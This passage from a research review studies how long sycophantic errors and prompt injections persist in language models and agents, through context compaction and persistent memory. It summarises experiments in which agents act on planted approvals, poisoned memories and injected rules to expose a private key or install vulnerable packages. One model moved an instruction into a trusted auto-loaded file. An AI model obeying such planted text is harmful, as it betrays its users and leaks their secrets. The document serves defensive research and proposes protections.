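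To test for fading, the researchers inserted five neutral exchanges, in which the user only asked for a word such as "noted", and then repeated the question. In one set of conversations, the user had disagreed politely, for instance by asking whether the answer could be something else. Llama 3.2 3B answered 24 of 47 questions correctly straight after giving in, 33 after the five exchanges, and 39 in a fresh context. The shortfall relative to the fresh context thus fell from 15 answers to 6. If it shrinks by a constant factor r per exchange and eventually disappears,

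$$15\,r^{5}=6,\qquad r\approx 0.83,\qquad \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/r)}\approx 3.8 .$$

The half-life would be about four exchanges, but a sample of 47 is too small to estimate it precisely. Three more correct answers after the delay would shorten it to 2.2 exchanges, and three fewer would lengthen it to 6.8. The calculation also assumes no residual floor, which two measurements can't test. With a floor of five answers, the decaying part would fall from 10 to 1, and its half-life would be 1.5 exchanges.

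Other conditions in the same study gave very different results. In the table, "Varied pressure" refers to single messages in 12 wordings, most more assertive than the polite disagreement. The half-lives come from the same formula, with the fresh-context result for the original wording as the baseline.

| Model and condition | Correct at once | After five exchanges | Fresh context | Half-life (exchanges) |
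|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, polite disagreement | 24 of 47 | 33 of 47 | 39 of 47 | 3.8 |
| The same, question reworded | 29 of 47 | 37 of 47 | 39 of 47 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, varied pressure | 1 of 70 | 4 of 70 | 38 of 70 | 41 |
| The same, question reworded | 11 of 70 | 27 of 70 | 38 of 70 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, varied pressure | 43 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 60 of 60 | no decay |

With varied pressure, rewording the final question changed the Llama model's half-life by a factor of ten. The half-life therefore depends as much on the wording of the question as on the model. The 70 cases also come from at most 37 different questions, so they are less informative than 70 independent cases.

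Neutral exchanges provide no evidence about a fixed fact, so a Bayesian filter would not recover the correct answer during them. The recovery after polite disagreement could come from dilution, as the false answer moves further back in the conversation. It could also be consistent with a filter if the model had only been going along with the user, because what a user wants to hear can change, and after a few exchanges on another matter it would be reasonable to stop deferring. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

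### Old and new values side by side

A statement can also be true at first and later become outdated, as when a user who asked for a cheap restaurant decides they want an expensive one. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied such changes in eight open models that search databases for hotels, restaurants and other services. After a change, the researchers tried to read both the old and new values from the model's activations at the places where the user had mentioned them. They identified the old value correctly in 87 to 90 percent of cases and the new one in 89 to 94 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing between the two.

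Both values remain readable because a transformer computes its record of each token once, and later text cannot revise it. Less obviously, no equally simple readout showed which value was current. Just before the model wrote its query, the readout favoured the new value in only 48 to 58 percent of cases.

To test whether an outdated value still affected the output, Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of dialogues. The dialogues in each pair had the same two values in the same places and differed only in their closing words, which determined whether the first value still applied. Blocking all later tokens from reading the first value lowered its log-odds against the other value by an average of 14.7 when it was current and 6.3 when it was outdated. The outdated mention therefore kept about 43 percent of its influence.

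They also followed real changes over time. Four turns after the user had changed a value, blocking the old mention still lowered the old value's log-odds by 4.7 to 11.6, depending on the model. Right after the change, the new mention had more influence than the old one in every model. By the fourth turn, the two were about equal in four models, and the old mention had more influence in the other four. Later restatements of the new value remained visible and could replace the influence of its first mention, so these results don't show that the models had gone back to the old value. The number of cases also fell from 727 to 334 over the four turns, so the turns don't all cover the same conversations.

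A Bayesian filter overwrites its belief at each update. Once the user has clearly switched to an expensive restaurant, the filter's belief in "cheap" is close to zero, and erasing the original request from the transcript would change nothing. A transformer keeps the old value alongside the new one, so it has to select the valid value each time it acts. In principle, it could still reach the filter's answer by reprocessing the whole history, as Dudley and colleagues' construction does. The blocking experiment shows that the old record still affects the calculation, but not that the resulting answer is wrong.

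Such shifts in log-odds hardly change the probabilities when the new value is already much more likely, so Dokme and Heck's study of natural errors is more useful for judging the consequences. After the user had changed a value, Qwen2.5-7B searched with the old one in 29 of 753 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 121 of 884. Blocking the old mention corrected 59 percent of these errors for Qwen and 39 percent for Llama, while blocking unrelated or random text corrected 7 to 11 percent. Blocking the old mention also spoiled about 1 percent or fewer of the searches that were already correct. An outdated value therefore causes some errors, but the models usually use the new one.

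The old statement can also influence the model through the text that follows it. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) studied sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", in which a reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted. Models abandon this reading at "ran" but become more likely to use its structure in the next sentence. The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence where the deer really was the object. In the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, replacing the internal records of "the deer" removed almost all of the effect.

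Ding also tested statements that a later sentence explicitly corrected. The old value still influenced predictions in eight of nine models, but in most of them the influence came through positions after the original statement. Hiding the statement only from the final answer would leave that influence in place. Deleting the statement and reprocessing the remaining text would remove the influence, unless that text repeats the old value.

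### How far do these results apply to frontier models?

None of the three main studies tested a leading proprietary model.

| Study | Models | Parameters | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shnaidman | Seven, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families | 1.5 to 14 billion | Probabilities of answer letters |
| Dutta and colleagues, local | Eight, from the Qwen 3.5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 families | 1 to 9 billion | Short written answers |
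| Dutta and colleagues, hosted | Six, from the Gemma 4, GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.8 families | 20 to 120 billion | Short written answers |
| Dokme and Heck | Eight, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families | 7 to 72 billion | Database queries and log-probabilities |

The hosted models are the closest to current frontier systems, and they did much better than the small ones. They accepted the falsehood in 4 to 22 percent of cases, 87 in all. When they were then asked to set the user's claims aside, they answered correctly in 79 of the 87 cases, compared with 75 in a fresh context, so removing the history brought no general benefit. But the history could still matter. In 32 cases where a GPT-OSS model had accepted the falsehood, it repeated the false answer 13 times after a history of social pressure and once after a neutral history.

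Larger models were also better at selecting the current value. In another of Dokme and Heck's tests, a model had to choose correctly in both of two dialogues that differed only in their final cue. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 3 percent of pairs and Llama-3.1-70B in 72 percent. But size didn't help everywhere. After a reset on MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B had about the same gap (0.272) as the 7B version (0.262).

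Many frontier models reason at length before they answer, whereas Shnaidman scored a single letter and Dutta and colleagues turned reasoning off or kept it low. Park and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning would help, but even with it their models changed about a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same. The conversations were also short, with at most four messages of pressure in Dutta and colleagues' main experiment. It is still unknown how a frontier model treats a claim that a user withdrew 100,000 tokens earlier.

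## How long does a prompt injection last within a session and across sessions?

A *prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, distinguish *direct* injections, which are in the user's own input, from *indirect* ones, which are in something the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a document. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give the example of a marketing page that causes an assistant to remember that its user prefers Brand X drinks, though the user never said so. The assistant may then favour Brand X in later conversations about shopping.

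A user who retracts a claim at least tells the model about it. Nobody retracts a prompt injection, because the user usually doesn't know that it exists. It can last in three forms:

- The original text lasts until it leaves the context, either because the session ends or because the conversation outgrows the window.
- A summary of the text lasts until a later compaction drops it.
- A record in *persistent memory*, the files or database entries that an agent keeps and reads again in later sessions, lasts until someone deletes or overwrites it.

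An injection can pass from one form to the next, so its influence may continue long after the original text has gone.

### Surviving compaction

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested planted text against the summarising prompts and code of nine open-source coding agents. The text claimed the user had approved a certain command in advance. Five of the agents lose track of who wrote each message when they prepare a conversation for the summary, and 87 to 100 percent of their summaries attributed the approval to the user. The other four keep each message's source, and none of their 60 summaries attributed the approval to the user.

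In a separate test with three summarising prompts, Dabirsiaghi compacted each conversation five times in a row. The planted text was present in 72, 89 and 94 percent of the first summaries, depending on the prompt. In all 54 conversations, planted text that was in the first summary was still in the fifth, and omitted text never returned. Survival in this test therefore depended entirely on the first summary and had no half-life. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each compaction works on the output of the previous one and can only discard more information. That explains why omitted text did not return, but a summary need not discard a standing instruction, which is the kind of thing a good summary should keep.

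The length of the conversation before compaction affected whether the agent acted on the approval. The table shows how often it ran the command afterwards, for one summarising prompt and one model.

| Tokens before compaction | Planted approval | Genuine approval from the user |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 5 of 5 | not given |
| 26,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 112,000 | 2 of 5 | not given |
| 263,000 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

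The agent acted on the planted approval in 10 of 10 runs at the two shorter summary lengths and 4 of 10 at the two longer ones. It never ran the command without an approval. Five runs per length are too few to estimate a rate of decay, but chance alone would rarely produce this difference. The drop does not mean that the agent detected the injection, because it acted on the genuine approval just as often. In a long summary the approval was one line among many, and the agent more often investigated before running anything.

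Those runs gave the summary to a fresh agent. When Dabirsiaghi ran one complete agent program instead, it executed the command in 3 of 6 sessions, and in none of 5 matching sessions without the planted text. The agent had inspected the suspicious material before compaction and expressed doubts about it. It ran the command only when the summary left out those doubts. A model's earlier replies can therefore preserve caution as well as errors.

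Compaction can also remove the rule that would have stopped an injection. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but the user's rules often exist only in the context and disappear if the summary omits them.

A summary can contain instructions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined summaries that two small open models wrote for themselves, with no attacker. On new test cases, 1.2 and 2.4 percent of the summaries stated a restriction that did not exist, and 0.1 and 1.3 percent stated a nonexistent approval. These are minimum figures, because readers checked only the summaries that an automatic rule had flagged. In 18 of 42 false approvals, someone had given the approval and then withdrawn it, but the summary left out the withdrawal.

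Chu then replaced the false approvals with neutral filler and reran the next stage of each task. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, but only from 17 to 11 of 48 in a later set. The edit had no clear effect on invented restrictions in the main test, where the agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs before the edit and 119 after it.

### Every session starts again

If an injection's influence halves every five turns, less than a trillionth of it remains after 200 turns of one conversation. But if the same 200 turns are split into ten sessions of 20, and each session starts by reading a file that contains the injected instruction, a quarter of the influence remains at turn ten of the tenth session, the same as at turn ten of the first. Each session restarts the count of turns since the last reading, so forgetting within a session does not add up across sessions.

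This is an extreme case of the filter's fifth prediction, that reading an injection again renews its influence. A new session has no memory of the earlier reading, so the record is new information each time, unlike a statement repeated within one conversation. Even an ideal reasoner would therefore give the record full weight in each session.

The influence of a stored injection in the nth later session is the product of three chances:

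$$I_n=S_n\times R_n\times A_n .$$

$S_n$ is the chance that the record still exists, $R_n$ the chance that the session retrieves it if it exists, and $A_n$ the chance that the model acts on it if the session retrieves it. In an invented example, the record has a 96 percent chance of surviving from each session to the next, sessions retrieve a surviving record half of the time, and the model acts on it in 60 percent of the sessions that retrieve it. Then $I_n=0.96^n\times0.5\times0.6$. The last column shows the result if the software loads the record automatically, so that $R_n$ is 1.

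| Later session | Record survives | Model acts, R = 0.5 | Model acts, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 29% | 58% |
| 5 | 82% | 24% | 49% |
| 17 | 50% | 15% | 30% |
| 50 | 13% | 4% | 8% |

The half-life is 17 sessions and depends only on the record's survival. With R = 0.5, the model acts on the record in an average of 7.2 sessions. If retrieval and action are independent from session to session, there is an 86 percent chance that the model acts on the record at least once in the first ten sessions. Fading within a session can lower A, such as when the relevant request usually comes late, but it lowers A by the same factor in every session.

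Copying can make an injection outlast its original record. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the original record from later copies, such as the account an agent stores after acting on an instruction. If each record has a 96 percent chance of surviving a session and a 10 percent chance of producing a copy, the expected number of records grows by 6 percent per session and doubles in about 12 sessions. The influence can persist indefinitely when the copying chance is above 4 percent, but below that the expected number of records shrinks and the influence fades.

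Yang and colleagues built 155 task sequences of up to 60 sessions each. In each sequence, the agent reads one piece of planted text once. They tested five memory systems, which store information as anything from extracted facts to networks of linked notes. All five were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Tailoring the planted text to the memory system increased the text's success by about 2 to 31 percent.

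### Which stage stops an injection?

Xie and colleagues measured each stage separately in 486 cases about shopping, travel and finance. In the first session, an agent received a request containing planted content, which it might save. The researchers then started a new session with only the stored files and records and gave the agent an ordinary request. In the table, "reached later context" is a share of the saved injections, and "acted on" is a share of those that reached the later context. All figures are averages over the three subjects.

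| Model | Saved | Reached later context | Acted on | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 48% | 96% | 89% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 89% | 79% | 47% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 83% | 78% | 63% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 72% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 98% | 67% | 64% |
| Average | 77% | 86% | 65% | 42% |

On average, injections failed most often at the action stage, but the stage varied by model. GLM-5.1 refused to save about half of the injections but acted on most of those that remained. Llama-3.1-8B saved nearly all of them but seldom acted on them. Two models can therefore have the same overall injection success rate but need different defences.

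Explicit refusals accounted for 71 percent of failures to save, and 79 percent of retrieval failures occurred because the agent did not search its memory. Records stored where the software loads them automatically always reached the later context, while records the agent had to look up did so about half the time.

What the injection contained mattered even more. Injections succeeded in 74 percent of cases when they planted false facts, 36 percent when they tried to change the agent's actions and 7 percent when they tried to change its preferences. In Wang's test within a single conversation, by contrast, planted preferences outlasted false facts. One possible reason is that the preferences that Xie and colleagues planted had to override criteria the agent already had, whereas an agent that looks up a price or a booking has nothing to check a false fact against.

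*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran 288 cases three times on each of four combinations of agent program and model. In one case, an imported note names a different recipient for a reimbursement, and the agent has to write an expense summary in a later session, when the note is no longer there. The table shows the results for indirect injections.

| Agent program and model | Saved | Acted on, if saved | Both |
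|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83% | 75% | 63% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75% | 76% | 57% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 57% |
| Claude Code, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 83% | 59% | 49% |

For three of the four combinations, action again failed more often than storage. Changing the agent program shifted the action rate by 12 to 17 percentage points, while changing the model shifted it by only 1 to 3. Storage rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and a follow-up repeated the attempt if the agent had not saved it.

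In 56 percent of the sessions with a saved rule, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and did nothing that looked abnormal. A user who sees a finished expense summary has little reason to search the agent's memory for a planted rule, so the rule is more likely to stay there.

### Instructions that are already in trusted files

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, skipped the storage stage by placing instructions directly in the files that configure an agent's behaviour, in the workspace of a fictional user. Their preliminary attempts to make agents overwrite these files by showing them outside text rarely worked, though the paper gives no success rate.

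Pulipaka and colleagues found almost the opposite for a different kind of memory. GPT-5.5 saved a false memory from text planted in a document in up to 99.8 percent of cases. The researchers had optimised the text. This kind of memory also exists to collect notes about the user, so the agent had less reason to guard it than a file of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of 200 planted memories about agent actions. Once a session had retrieved a planted memory, models took the action it was meant to cause in 60 to 89 percent of tests. Storage therefore seems to vary more between systems than the other two stages do.

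In one experiment by Gadgil and colleagues, an agent worked through three sessions. In the first it did a task that the planted instruction affected, in the second an unrelated task, and in the third a task like the first. The three instructions tested were to expose a private key, to install an outdated software package with known flaws, and to recommend a particular credit card. The researchers ran ten trials for each combination of model and instruction, and the table shows averages across the instructions.

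| Model | Acted, first session | Acted, third session | Instruction still on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 37% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23% | 30% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 33% | 73% |

A model can refuse an injected instruction without removing it. Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the instruction to do so was still on file after every trial. When Opus recognised the credit card rule as an injection, it usually told the user and recommended deleting the rule, but didn't delete it. A later session with a less careful model could still act on the rule. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but in one case it moved the instruction to the workspace's most trusted file, which the software loads automatically. A was therefore zero for that session, but R rose to 1 for all later ones.

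The change between the first and third sessions is a poor measure of forgetting. The rate at which Haiku installed the package fell from 80 to 10 percent, mainly because the package was already installed. The rate at which it exposed the key rose from 60 to 100 percent. By then the planted code was also in a file the agent had written in the first session, and Gadgil and colleagues suggest that this made the model less suspicious.

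### Does distance weaken a stored injection?

Few experiments vary only the distance between an injection and the action it targets. Wang and colleagues did so with MemHarmBench. They exposed Claude Code to one planted rule about which option to rank first, then gave it up to four sessions of unrelated business tasks. They saved copies of its memory along the way and gave each copy the same test. They ran 120 cases per model.

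| Unrelated sessions | GPT-5: rule on file | GPT-5: acted | Gemini-2.5-Flash: rule on file | Gemini-2.5-Flash: acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 42 | 48 | 30 |
| 2 | 56 | 39 | 44 | 27 |
| 4 | 52 | 36 | 40 | 24 |

If the number of actions falls toward zero by a constant factor per session, its half-life is about 18 sessions for GPT-5 and 12 for Gemini. Extrapolating this far from four sessions is very uncertain, and the data can't show whether the number would level off above zero. The number of actions was also noisy. For each model, nine cases changed from action to no action between the first and last tests, and three changed the other way.

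The loss of records is clearer, because each model lost eight and none came back. It also accounts for most of the decline in actions. Actions per surviving record went from 0.70 to 0.69 for GPT-5 and from 0.63 to 0.60 for Gemini, so a rule that survived four sessions was about as effective as a new one. This matches the product of three chances if S falls and A stays the same.

None of the unrelated tasks required the agent to use, correct or delete the rule. In real use, contradictory notes or a user's complaint could lead to a record being removed sooner, and repeated use could produce copies. Copying is possible in Yang and colleagues' longer sequences because the agents keep writing to memory as they work.

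### Defences at each stage

The most direct defence is to record where text came from and keep that information with every copy. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, no agent that kept each message's source presented the planted approval as the user's own. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check for programs that lose the source. It compares everything a summary attributes to the user with what the user wrote. The check caught 77 percent of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2 percent of the legitimate content, though an attacker who knew about it could probably evade it more often. Asking the summarising model to ignore injected instructions was much less effective, leaving false attributions in 46 to 62 percent of summaries, depending on the model.

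*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes a related check that removes entries the conversation does not support. This could catch invented approvals like those in Chu's study. But planted text is in the conversation, so a check for injections must also establish who wrote it. Chu prevented some inventions by replacing a vague remark in the system prompt that some actions need approval with a sentence that says where such requirements come from. This cut unsupported restrictions from 1.8 to 0.3 percent of summaries on new tasks.

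A second defence is *review before writing to memory*. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of any change to files that control an agent's behaviour. Automatic filters are not yet an adequate substitute. Xie and colleagues tested four filters that check individual inputs for prompt injections. None detected more than 15 percent of the injections on arrival, or more than 36 percent when the stored text reappeared in a later session. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, find that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover attacks on memory, and that agents designed to write and retrieve more aggressively are easier to exploit. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes work on dedicated defences as new and limited. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced storage of false memories, but not reliably across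 models or against attackers who adapted to them.

Limits on *retrieval and authority* reduce R and A. Loading a record only when a task needs it would roughly halve its influence if Xie and colleagues' retrieval rates applied. Gadgil and colleagues suggest separate tiers of memory, in which less trusted records can supply facts but can't override safety rules. This would still let in false facts, which were the most successful type of injection in Xie and colleagues' tests. Information about a record's scope helps somewhat. When a field in the planted document marked the rule as applying to a different record, Wang and colleagues' agents saved the rule 20 percentage points less often, but they still followed about two thirds of the rules they had saved.

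*Expiry* puts an upper limit on S. In the worked example with R = 0.5, deleting every record after ten sessions would reduce the average number of affected sessions from 7.2 to 2.4. The chance that the model ever acts on the record would fall only from 88 to 86 percent, because the first action usually comes early. Expiry therefore works better against injections that do a little harm each time, such as a biased recommendation, than against those that need to succeed only once. It also deletes legitimate preferences unless the user confirms them again. None of these studies tests expiry.

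*Deletion* ends a record's influence only if it removes everything that carries that influence. The experiments on withdrawn claims found that removing text works better than telling a model to disregard it, but the instruction may also be in a summary, a later copy or a file the agent wrote while following it. In Haiku's case, deleting the planted rule after the first session would have left behind the code written because of it. Finding such leftovers requires a log that links each stored item to the text it came from, so deletion depends on the same record of sources as the first defence.
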